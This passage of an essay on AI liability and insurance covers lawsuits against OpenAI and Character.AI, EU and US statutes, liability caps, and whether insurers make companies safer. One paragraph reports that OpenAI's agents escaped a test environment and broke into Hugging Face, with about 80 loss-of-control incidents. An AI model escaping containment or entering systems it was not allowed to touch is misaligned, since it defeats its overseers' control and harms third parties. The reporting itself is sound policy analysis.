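In another case, ChatGPT user Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Lawyers for the two estates allege that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate on the ground that Adams's estate was suing in state court. A state court has grouped the Adams case with a dozen others against OpenAI. The economic argument for liability is strongest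 in Adams's case because she was a third party.

Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, filed three more lawsuits against OpenAI in October. At least eight American states are suing the company over harm to ChatGPT's users, and British Columbia is suing it over a school shooting.

### When the defendant runs out of money

Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The filing shows what judgment-proof means in practice. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company estimated its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, and hoped to resolve all the legal claims against it at once, including private lawsuits and investigations by states and foreign regulators. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses private lawsuits, and people with unsettled injury claims usually get a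 share only of what is left after secured lenders are paid.

There may not be much money left for creditors. On 2 December Character.ai announced that it would sell its app to a new firm, Smirks and Pangs, and a technology licence to Disney for $20 million. The app sale includes $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*, and both sales still need a judge's approval, with a hearing due on 7 December. Together they would bring in $44.7 million in cash for all the creditors, less than half of Wolf River's lowest estimate of its damages from one false story.

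In court, Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on lawsuits and high costs. The costs look like the larger problem, and the company would have struggled even if no user had been injured. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites the chief executive's declaration, which puts computing costs at $56.1 million from January to August 2026 and losses at $8 million to $9 million a month.

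Garcia's decision to sue Google as well mattered because the start-up was so short of money. Google had agreed to a $2.7 billion licensing deal with the start-up in 2024 and hired its founders. It joined the settlement. Later plaintiffs will also want a defendant that can pay. Disney and the former Character.AI employees it hired negotiated releases from legal liability, but the judge declined to approve them when letting the sale process go ahead, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, a Swedish report drawing on Reuters.

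### California's suit over a danger to the public

The plaintiffs in all these cases say that somebody has already lost money, a job or a life, but California's suit against OpenAI rests largely on the danger of harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face after escaping from a test environment. California sued on 16 November, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) sets out the state's two claims. One is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. The other is that such testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or threatens a community or a considerable number of people.

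Public nuisance is a flexible doctrine, and American courts disagree about how far it extends. Three paint makers agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million after California courts held that promoting lead paint for homes had created a public nuisance. By contrast, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million public nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids in 2021. The doctrine is attractive for AI because a state could use it to stop dangerous testing without waiting for a victim who can prove a loss.

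The size of the fines depends on how a court counts violations, because California asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each one. If the court counted one violation for each of the roughly 80 incidents in which OpenAI reported losing control of its agents, each defendant would owe about $200,000. If it counted one for each of a million misled users, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The fines could matter less than court-ordered changes in how the company works, which Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports the state is seeking. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

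OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published since the break-in. OpenAI itself supplied the figure of 80 incidents in answer to the attorney general, which could give developers a reason to record less about future losses of control.

### What the statutes add

Europe has made the largest change. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. The new directive explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A manufacturer is strictly liable if its product was defective and caused death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm),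 damage to private property or the loss of private data. It can also be liable for defects it introduces later through updates, and it cannot use a contract to escape liability to the victim.

The directive helps victims most through its rules on proof. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. The company may then try to rebut the presumption. These rules would have helped the Raines, who must otherwise explain why a model wrote what it wrote.

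The directive would not have helped Moffatt, Wolf River or Mobley, because it does not cover purely financial loss, damage to a company's reputation or discrimination. It is less clear whether the directive covers harm from bad advice. Its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot's developer could argue that a harmful answer is also only information. The victim would reply that the defect lies in the software that produced the answer. I think courts will take years to settle this.

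In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases that require proof of fault. It would have let courts presume a causal link between a company's carelessness and an AI system's output, including in discrimination cases. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European applicant in Mobley's position therefore depends on national law and older rules against discrimination.

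In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective goods, but lawyers have long doubted whether it covers software supplied without a physical object. The Law Commission began a review of the law in 2025. Self-driving cars already have a simpler rule under a 2018 act, which makes the car's insurer pay the victim first. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

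California's SB 53, the best-known American statute on frontier AI, gives victims no right to damages. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A company that breaks these rules can owe the state up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can sue for that money. A person injured by a frontier model in California therefore relies on general accident law. Since January 2026, a narrower California law, SB 243, has let people claim damages if they are injured because a companion chatbot lacked the required safeguards. They can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

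Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers under federal law. Senator Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers disclose how the systems work and where they fail.

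Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could matter more than either bill. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in July 2025. Supporters tried again that autumn through a defence bill, and 36 attorneys general opposed the attempt (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An override aimed at AI statutes would threaten SB 53 and SB 243. The suits over Setzer and Raine rest mainly on ordinary accident law, so they would be at risk only if Congress worded the override broadly enough to cover accident law too.

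### How contracts move the loss

After a court decides who owes the victim, contracts determine which company ultimately pays, and developers usually write those contracts. A common clause limits what the developer owes a business customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous twelve months. OpenAI's terms for consumers have set the limit at twelve months of fees or $100, whichever is greater.

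Suppose the appliance retailer pays $24,000 a year for its model, and the model invents repair steps that ruin $200,000 worth of washing machines. Even if the developer accepts all the blame, the retailer recovers only $24,000 and bears the other $176,000.

The cap also weakens the developer's incentive to fix the model. If 100 retailers are in the same position, a repair that halves the errors would together save them $10 million a year. It would save the developer nothing, because each retailer would still lose $100,000 and the developer would still owe each one $24,000. Retailers could bargain for a higher cap, though small ones would struggle to get one.

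Copyright is the main exception. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all promised to defend business customers if a rights holder sues them over a model's output, and to pay the resulting damages. This makes economic sense, because only the developer knows what it trained the model on. It also helps sales, because companies had been nervous about using the output. A customer can typically lose this protection by switching off the filters, altering the output or using material that it knew was infringing. The promises also don't cover claims unrelated to copyright, such as those over a ruined washing machine or from a rejected job applicant.

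A cap binds only the companies that signed the contract. The owner of the washing machine never agreed to it and can still sue the developer directly, though it is usually difficult to prove that the model was at fault. Most people will complain to the retailer instead. The deployer then pays, or its insurer does if the policy covers AI. If the deployer is too small to pay and has no cover, the customer bears the loss.

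### What companies changed after the lawsuits

The clearest changes concern children, and they came at a time when almost everyone was putting pressure on the companies.

| Date | Lawsuits | Regulators, lawmakers and press | Product changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI's maker | Newspapers cover Setzer's death | Character.AI announces new protections for minors the same day |
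| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | More than 40 attorneys general write to 12 AI companies; the press reports on Meta's chatbot rules | OpenAI promises parental controls; Meta restricts what its chatbots discuss with teenagers |
| September 2025 | More families sue Character.AI's maker | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies; parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
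| October 2025 | Earlier suits continue | California enacts SB 243; senators propose banning companion chatbots for minors | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s |

Character.AI's first response is the best evidence that a lawsuit changed a product. The company announced it on the day Garcia sued, before most regulators had taken an interest. However, the company said that some of the measures were already in place, and it had known about the death for months. Its decision to end such chats for minors is much weaker evidence, because the company announced it a year later, about two weeks after California's governor signed SB 243 and a day after the senators proposed their ban.

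OpenAI's case is similarly mixed. Thubron attributes several changes to the Raines' suit, including a rule that ChatGPT would no longer discuss suicide with under-18s. But the attorneys general had sent their letter the day before the suit was filed. *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*, from the California Attorney General's Office, lists OpenAI among the recipients, and California wrote to the company separately in September. OpenAI also relaxed some of its mental health restrictions a month after tightening them, while the suit was still pending.

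Meta restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers in August 2025 after Reuters reported on its internal rules and senators demanded answers, without a lawsuit over a death like Setzer's or Raine's. Bad publicity and political pressure can evidently produce similar changes without a wrongful-death suit. But much of the publicity about the other companies came from lawsuits. Garcia's complaint put her son's conversations in the newspapers, and she and Adam Raine's father later testified in the Senate. Goldberg and Zipursky describe this effect, which makes it almost impossible to separate the lawsuits' own contribution from that of publicity and political pressure.

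These announcements also do not establish that fewer young people came to harm. That would require figures on harm before and after each change, ideally compared with figures from a company that changed nothing. Teenagers can also get around an age limit by lying about their age. Regulators continued to shape the product after bankruptcy interrupted the private lawsuits. State attorneys general opposed the sale of Character.AI's user data, including children's chat records, and the buyer is not taking the accounts or data of anyone under 18.

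## How insurers can make their customers safer, and when they fail

A company that fears a lawsuit like Garcia's can buy liability insurance, but being insured can then weaken its incentive to take care, a problem known as moral hazard. Several legal scholars argue that insurance can instead make companies more careful than the threat of a lawsuit alone would, which they call regulation by insurance. They reason that an insurer wants fewer accidents because it pays for them. It can find out how careful each customer is, charge careful customers less and turn away the worst. Insurance makes the public safer if customers respond by taking more care and this prevents more harm than moral hazard causes.

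The argument can fail at any of these steps, including the first. A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, so a harm for which nobody can sue costs it nothing. Comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) raise this objection to the suggestion that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs of the harm they do, and argue that insurance probably won't work without liability.

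### What a $50,000 precaution is worth

Suppose a freight broker lets an AI agent book shipments. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance that the agent makes a mistake that leaves the broker owing its customers $5 million, so the expected loss is $100,000 a year. The insurer adds 60 per cent for its costs and profit (the loading) and charges $160,000. The broker could halve the chance of the mistake by spending $50,000 a year on people to review the agent's largest bookings.

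| The broker's position | What the review saves the broker each year | Gain after paying for the review |
|---|---|---|
| Insured, and the premium falls with the risk | $80,000 | $30,000 |
| Insured, and the premium stays the same | $0 | −$50,000 |
| Uninsured, and able to pay $5 million | $50,000 | $0 |
| Uninsured, with only $1 million to lose | $10,000 | −$40,000 |

If the insurer can check that the reviews take place, it can cut the premium to $80,000, and the broker will pay for them. If it can't check, or doesn't, the premium stays at $160,000 and the broker would lose $50,000 by paying for the reviews. They would still prevent harm, but the insurer would keep the saving. The discount doesn't have to be exact, since any cut of more than $50,000 is enough.

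Checking costs money too. If the broker has to pay $20,000 a year for an inspector, the gain shrinks to $10,000. A smaller broker with the same odds of a $500,000 loss would pay a premium of only $16,000, less than the inspector costs, so no insurer would send one. This fits with people in the industry telling Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

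A cheaper device is the deductible, the first part of any loss, which the customer pays. With a $1 million deductible, the broker would pay an average of $20,000 a year in losses. The reviews would halve that, but a saving of $10,000 wouldn't persuade the broker to spend $50,000 on them.

The insurer's motives are also mixed. At a premium of $160,000 it collects $60,000 more than it expects to pay out, but at $80,000 it collects only $30,000 more, so it earns less from a safer customer. Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that each insurer gains in the short term from making its own customers safer, while insurers as a group gain in the long term if the world stays risky. The usual answer is competition. If one insurer keeps charging $160,000 to a broker that has started reviewing bookings, a rival can offer $100,000 and still make money. And once an insurer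 has fixed a premium for the year, it keeps the savings from every accident its customer avoids.

However, competition can discourage insurers from investing in prevention. An insurer might spend years working out which reviews prevent mistakes, only for a rival to copy the list and charge less. Trout cites studies in which insurers with a monopoly invested more in preventing losses.

### When insurance is better than no insurance

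Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, has set out the most careful version of the argument. The model starts with the ideal company of liability theory, which has no insurance and already takes the right amount of care, so insurance cannot improve on it. Real companies fall short for various reasons, which Trout calls distortions. Moral hazard lowers care further, and does so more as the policy limit rises, while the insurer's pricing, inspections and conditions raise care. Insurance has a net regulatory effect, meaning that it increases care overall, only if the insurer's influence outweighs moral hazard. This is possible only if a distortion had already left care too low.

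The broker with $1 million is an example of a judgment-proof firm. Its expected cost is only $20,000 a year, so it will not spend $50,000 on reviews. If a law made it buy full insurance priced according to its risk, the reviews would save it $80,000, so it would pay for them. The law is necessary because no sensible owner would volunteer to pay $160,000 to avoid an expected cost of $20,000. Trout cites research on oil and gas drilling which found that firms took less care when they could escape their debts, and that compulsory cover improved matters.

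Insurance can also correct managers' neglect of dangers they have never seen, because a bill for $160,000 arrives every year.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue went further in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), arguing that insurers could sometimes regulate safety better than governments. They give their reasons in a shorter version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*. An insurer that misjudges a risk loses money, whereas an official who misjudges it usually doesn't. Insurers can also give customers a choice about precautions that a government would require. Suppose a second broker would have to spend $120,000 on reviews to prevent the same $50,000 in expected losses. A law requiring reviews would force it to waste $70,000, but an insurer would let it skip them and pay the higher premium.

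Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are the leading sceptics. They think most of what insurers do to make customers safer only offsets the carelessness that insurance itself encourages. In the example, an uninsured broker that can pay $5 million breaks even on the reviews and would probably buy them anyway, because few owners would be comfortable risking that much. It stops buying them once it has insurance at a flat price, and starts again if the insurer offers a discount for reviewing. The discount works, but it leaves customers no safer than they were before they bought insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz similarly see deductibles as a smaller amount of insurance, not as a tool for controlling the insured. Trout replies that even small deductibles can change behaviour more than their size would suggest.

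I think the sceptics are right that to show insurers make the world safer, somebody has to compare what happened with what would have happened without them, not just find an insurer that rewards care.

### Fires

Trout and colleagues begin with the Philadelphia mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, that Franklin founded in 1752. They credit it with encouraging people to build in brick and with improving firefighters' equipment. Fire is a good case for the theory because a homeowner who builds in brick also protects the neighbours, who contribute nothing. An insurer that covers the whole street benefits from every fire prevented there, so it has a stronger reason to promote brick than any single owner.

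The company could also lose customers by being strict. In 1781 it stopped insuring houses with trees in front of them, because trees got in the way of firefighters. Three years later, homeowners who wanted to keep their trees founded a rival insurer.

New York's great fire of 1835 put most of the city's fire insurers out of business, according to the National Academies' *Paying the Price* (1998). That same year, a Rhode Island mill owner, Zachariah Allen, asked his insurer for a discount because he had made his mill harder to burn. The insurer refused, since it charged all mills the same rate. Allen and other mill owners then founded a mutual insurer that inspected its members' buildings. In 1866 insurers set up a national board, which wrote construction standards and tried to suppress arson, an extreme case of moral hazard. In 1894 they created Underwriters Laboratories, which went on to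 test electrical goods for fire risk.

Cities became much less likely to burn down, but over the same period they also passed building laws, laid water mains, hired full-time firefighters and replaced candles and gas lamps with electric light. Insurers helped write some of the laws, so their contribution is hard to separate from the rest, and Trout and colleagues don't estimate how many fires the insurers prevented. Allen's mutual is better evidence than the general trend, because it changed the premium and the inspections for a known group of mills whose owners had been unable to get either change from an ordinary insurer.

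### Cars

Car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, which rates how well cars protect people in a crash, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout says this work contributed to a 90 per cent fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century.

Most of that fall came too early for the institute to have caused it. Americans died on the roads at a rate of about 24 for every 100 million miles driven in 1921, about 5 in 1960 and about 1.5 in 2000. The rate had dropped by almost 80 per cent by 1960, a year after the institute was founded. It dropped by a further 70 per cent over the next four decades, but in that period the federal safety agency and campaigners against drunk driving were also working to reduce deaths, and states made people wear seat belts. The institute began publishing its own crash-test ratings only in 1995, more than 15 years after the government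 started publishing results.

Narrower evidence is more convincing. Trout cites research that found cars with better-rated headlights have fewer crashes at night. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied American drivers who let an insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount, so the insurer could observe care and reward it. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30 per cent safer still once they were monitored.

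Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied what happens when more people have car insurance, and found strong evidence of moral hazard. Cover on its own seems to have made drivers less careful, which is consistent with the monitoring study, where a discount tied to how people drove made them more careful.

Insurers can also pay for safety that individual customers would not buy. A hidden transmitter called LoJack helps police find a stolen car. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so each transmitter protects every car in the area, but only its buyer pays for it. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that insurers often take 20 per cent off the premium for customers who fit one.

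### Workplaces and fuel tanks

American states began passing workers' compensation laws in the 1910s. These laws made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault and required them to insure against the cost. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and Trout reports that injury rates fell by 50 per cent between 1926 and 1945.

That fall may have other causes. The Depression came in the middle of it, and employers who cut staff tend to keep experienced workers, who have fewer accidents. Factories also bought newer machines. And the laws did not make every workplace safer. The economic historian Price Fishback found that fatal accidents in coal mines became more common after states adopted workers' compensation. Mine owners now paid more for injuries but could do little to prevent them, because miners worked mostly out of their sight, while the miners could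 expect more money if they were hurt. In Trout's terms, the owners could not observe care, so moral hazard outweighed their added incentive to prevent accidents.

Many insurers use experience rating, which bases a firm's premium on its own claims record. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite evidence that this made workplaces safer, especially in larger firms. This makes sense because a firm with 5,000 workers has enough injuries for an insurer to notice an improvement, while a firm with ten workers might go years without an injury by luck.

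Petrol stations provide the clearest comparison I know of between insurance that is priced by risk and insurance that isn't. Their underground tanks sometimes leak, and owners in the United States must show that they can pay for the clean-up. Some states ran public funds for this that charged careful and careless owners the same. When one state closed its fund, owners had to buy private insurance, and the price began to depend on the condition of the tank. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found that the frequency of leaks fell by more than 20 per cent, which prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved more than $400 million.

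Trout cites this research as evidence that insurance works for catastrophic pollution, and contrasts it with studies in which cover for routine pollution did little good or even made the pollution worse. But $400 million divided by 3,000 is about $130,000 a leak, far below Trout's $100 million threshold for a large accident. The study is better evidence that insurers can reduce small, frequent harms. It also compares private insurance with a public fund that set no price on risk, so it shows what pricing can do, but not whether insured owners were more careful than they would have been with no cover.

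### What anaesthetists found in the claim files

Malpractice insurers in the 1980s did little to reward careful doctors. The Cato Institute's *Reforming Medical Malpractice Insurance* explains that premiums barely reflected an individual doctor's record, so every doctor in the same specialty and area shared the cost of one doctor's negligent act. Yet insurers helped to save lives in anaesthesia by letting people read their files, and this is one of the most admired cases of insurers doing so.

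In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists persuaded insurers to open their records of closed claims. Anaesthetists who read them found that about a third of the injuries involved breathing, and that most of these ended in death or brain damage. In one common type of accident, the doctor put the breathing tube into the patient's gullet instead of the windpipe and did not notice in time. The reviewers judged that two devices would have prevented most such deaths and injuries: a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath. With these devices, a tube in the wrong place soon sets off an alarm.

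Harvard's teaching hospitals, which jointly own their insurer, had already noticed that anaesthetists were about 3 per cent of the doctors it insured but accounted for about 12 per cent of its losses. The hospitals adopted standards for monitoring patients in 1985, and the national anaesthetists' society followed a year later. Before the change, the Harvard hospitals had recorded 10 serious anaesthetic accidents among about 757,000 relatively healthy patients. Afterwards they recorded one among 244,000.

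At the old rate, we would expect about three accidents in the second group, so the difference could be luck. The devices were also spreading for other reasons, and drugs and training were improving. A later trial in Denmark randomly assigned more than 20,000 surgical patients to have a pulse oximeter or not, and found no significant difference in complications, but it was far too small to show whether the devices prevent accidents this rare. I still find the case fairly convincing, mainly because the files identified a specific mechanism that the devices are able to detect.

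Harvard's insurer could tell from the size of its payouts which doctors to worry about, but the evidence of what caused the deaths was in the medical records and expert opinions that lawyers had gathered for each case. These files covered only the patients who had complained. The Cato Institute article estimates that about 10 per cent of negligent injuries led to a claim. That is more than the 2 per cent in the estimate given earlier, but still a small and probably unusual sample.

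### Customers who do not want advice

In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff (2013) list seven ways insurers influence their customers: varying the price, choosing whom to insure, designing the contract, managing claims, giving safety advice, paying for research and lobbying public regulators. Baker and Swedloff point out that an insurer's advice has an advantage over a consultant's because the insurer pays for the accident if the advice turns out to be bad.

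They also describe a market in which insurers do almost none of this. Directors' and officers' insurance covers companies and their executives when shareholders sue them. Baker and Sean Griffith found that these insurers gave no discounts for specific precautions and did not make cover depend on any. One insurance executive recalled sending a customer a detailed set of recommendations. The customer sent it straight back and, the executive said, did not want it in its files.

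Baker and Griffith think the explanation lies in who buys the policy. Executives choose it, and they would rather not have an insurer monitor them. Because shareholders pay for it, the executives can spend a little more of the shareholders' money to avoid being monitored.

Swedloff finds in *How Law Firms Purchase Malpractice Insurance* that law firms often ask insurers for help avoiding mistakes, because insurance cannot cover all the damage a malpractice claim does to a firm. The insurer's ownership also matters. Trout notes that nearly all the well-known successes of regulation by insurance involve mutuals, whose customers own them and share the savings when accidents become rarer.

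### Cyber insurance before 2019

Cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking and stolen data, is the closest precedent for AI insurance because it also covers a fast-changing technology that insurers do not understand well. The two sides draw opposite lessons from it.

The market grew out of a 2002 California law, the first in America to require companies to tell people when their data had been stolen. People who found out could sue, and companies bought insurance against the lawsuits. *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 study that put the average company's legal costs after a breach at $1.07 million, more than it spent investigating the breach.

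In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to work out how to make this market grow. Officials expected insurers to make computer networks safer, as they had made buildings safer with sprinklers. Insurers had data from past claims, could offer discounts for the defences that worked, and renewed their policies every year, whereas a new regulation could take many years.

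Schwarcz and Wolff argue that almost none of this happened. In their account, insurers tried to judge how careful customers were by sending them long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, even if some old accounts still needed only a password. It could also say that it encrypted its data, even if it did so badly. A proper technical inspection would have revealed these gaps, but it would have been slow and expensive. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) add that brokers and customers pressed for light checks, and that insurers agreed for fear of losing business.

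Because insurers could not tell good security from bad, most set premiums mainly by a company's revenue and industry. A company deciding whether to spend $50,000 on better security would pay the same premium either way.

Insurers also had trouble finding out which defences worked. Anaesthetists could learn from claim files what had gone wrong, but a cyber insurer's file often doesn't record which safeguards the company had in place, partly because the lawyers who oversee investigations prefer not to have such findings written down. Hackers also adapt, so unlike a sprinkler, a defence that worked last year may not work this year.

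### The ransomware losses

In ransomware attacks, criminals lock a company's files and demand money to release them. Claims for these attacks jumped in 2019 and 2020, which insurers had not expected, and they doubled or tripled premiums for many customers. Schwarcz and Wolff take this as proof that insurers knew little about predicting or preventing the attacks.

Trout disputes this reading with figures on loss ratios. A loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims, and insurers typically aim for 40 to 60 per cent. In 2017 two cyberattacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion. American cyber insurers nevertheless had a loss ratio of 32.4 per cent that year, lower than in the years before. Trout blames the later losses on the pandemic, when staff suddenly worked from home on poorly protected computers, which almost nobody had foreseen.

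The pandemic can explain only part of the rise in losses. The loss ratio had already risen to roughly 45 per cent in 2019, before COVID-19 led people to work from home, and it reached about 67 per cent in 2020. Schwarcz and Wolff also date the surge in ransomware to 2019.

Profits are a poor measure of safety. An insurer can profit from customers who are hacked every year if it charges them enough. If every insurer doubles its premiums and the attacks continue as before, the loss ratio halves. Trout concedes that these figures show little about whether insurers priced individual customers correctly, and that exclusions and low limits for the worst events helped to keep the business profitable. The loss ratios therefore support the claim that cyber insurers could stay solvent, which Schwarcz and Wolff do not deny, but they don't show that insured companies became harder to hack.

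### Scans and required controls

Trout's better argument concerns what insurers did next. Many now scan their customers' systems for weaknesses throughout the year instead of relying on an annual questionnaire, sometimes using data from the cloud companies that host those systems. Insurers also now agree on some minimum defences, so a company that wants cover generally needs multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection (software that watches each computer for signs of an attack). Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, likewise credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard.

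Requiring a defence avoids one of the problems with discounts. The insurer only needs to be confident that the defence is worth having and to check that the customer has it. It doesn't need to know whether the defence is worth $30,000 or $80,000 to that particular customer.

It is harder to say how many attacks this prevented. Loss ratios fell after 2021, but premiums had risen sharply by then. Trout says premiums have since returned to their earlier levels, in which case claims must have fallen too. Better defences may be the reason, but police had also broken up several ransomware gangs, more companies kept backups and refused to pay ransoms, and technology firms had begun to switch on multi-factor authentication by default. Companies that had seen a competitor shut down for a week also had reason to improve their defences without an insurer's prompting.

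In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan published one of the few comparisons of companies' defences with their insurance claims, using questionnaires its customers had filled in. Companies that automatically applied secure settings to their computers were nearly six times less likely to suffer a successful attack. Those that used multi-factor authentication were only 1.4 times less likely to, and it helped mainly when a company used it everywhere. These are correlations, and a company that looks after its settings is probably careful in other ways. But they suggest that multi-factor authentication, the defence insurers insisted on most, may not have been the most effective. An insurer could test a defence by requiring it of some customers a year before the others and comparing the two groups' claims.

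Trout also replies that premiums can help even if insurers can't recognise good security. Even a crude premium rises as a company does more business, which discourages the company from expanding a risky activity too fast. Shavell found this activity-level effect in strict liability. The argument is reasonable, but it works only if the premium is tied to the risky activity itself. If an insurer charges the freight broker by revenue, the broker can hand ten times as many bookings to its AI agent and pay nothing extra until its sales go up.

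### How far the comparison with AI goes

The two sides partly agree about AI. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may do well with driverless cars, because crashes are frequent and hard to hide. Trout accepts that insurers will need help from governments, including clearer liability and rules that make companies disclose more. They disagree about chatbots and agents. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to know even less about these than about computer networks, because companies rarely have to report failures and experts do not agree on what makes such systems safe. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require tests, audits and reports early rather than wait for insurers, as officials did after 2012.

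Trout thinks the shortage of past claims matters less than it seems. An insurer can attack an AI system on purpose to see how it fails (known as red-teaming) and repeat the test the next month for little money, whereas nobody could cause a meltdown to find out how safe a nuclear reactor was. AI failures are also often mistakes that involve no opponent trying to get around the defences.

That would remove the difficulty of observing care, but not customers' dislike of inspections, which was as big an obstacle in cyber insurance. Scanning caught on there partly because an insurer can do much of it over the internet without troubling the customer. An insurer could test a shop's public chatbot in the same way, but to test an agent that books freight inside a company's own systems, it would need the customer to give it access.

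## What AI insurance covers, excludes and demands

Few businesses that use AI have bought insurance for it. Most have ordinary policies that do not mention AI but may still pay for an AI accident. The hardware shop whose chatbot gave advice that ruined a limestone floor relied on this kind of silent cover. A general liability policy pays when a business accidentally damages someone's property, and the usual wording does not distinguish a clerk's bad advice from a chatbot's.

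National Law Review sets out arguments the insurer could still raise. Under a general liability policy, the insurer could deny that a chatbot's output counts as an accident. Under a professional liability (errors and omissions) policy, it could argue that an architect who copied an AI system's answer was not exercising professional judgment. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces such disputes to one uncertainty: whether AI caused the loss, was the tool someone used to cause it, was the product that failed, or was merely part of the background.

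In 2024, criminals used faked video calls to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer about $25 million. Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that a claim for such a loss could fall under crime, cyber or social-engineering cover, and that insurers would probably dispute whether the employee made the transfer voluntarily.

Two widely quoted figures put the silent share of AI cover above 90 per cent. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times, attributes one to the insurance broker Aon. The other covers only AI agents and comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), produced with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere. The two estimates are probably not independent, because an Aon executive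 co-wrote the AIUC report. Both firms also earn money when companies buy separate AI cover.

Customers seem less worried. For *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) surveyed 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions at companies in six countries. More than 60 per cent of those at medium and large companies believed their employers were already insured against the risks of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Their policies may cover those risks, but the companies can't be sure until somebody makes a claim.

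Insurers want to end silent cover, where a policy covers AI losses without mentioning AI, because they based the premium on human mistakes. A shop clerk who gives bad advice misleads one customer at a time, whereas a chatbot can repeat the same advice to thousands before anyone notices. Joe Lam, who helped to write the main AI exclusions, told Insurance Journal (2026) that without them an underwriter might refuse to insure a business at all. On that argument, the shop is better off with a policy that excludes its chatbot than with no policy.

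### The exclusion forms

Most American insurers use standard policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026.

| Form | Cover it changes | What it removes if the loss arises out of generative AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | The limestone floor, or a customer's lungs after the bleach advice |
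| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation | An AI-written advertisement that libels a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage | A deck that collapses after the builder has left, if AI worked out the load |

None of these forms would have affected Air Canada's dispute with Moffatt, who lost only money. General liability policies don't usually cover purely financial losses, so a company in Air Canada's position would seek coverage under its errors and omissions policy.

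The phrase "arising out of" could make the exclusions very broad. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim.

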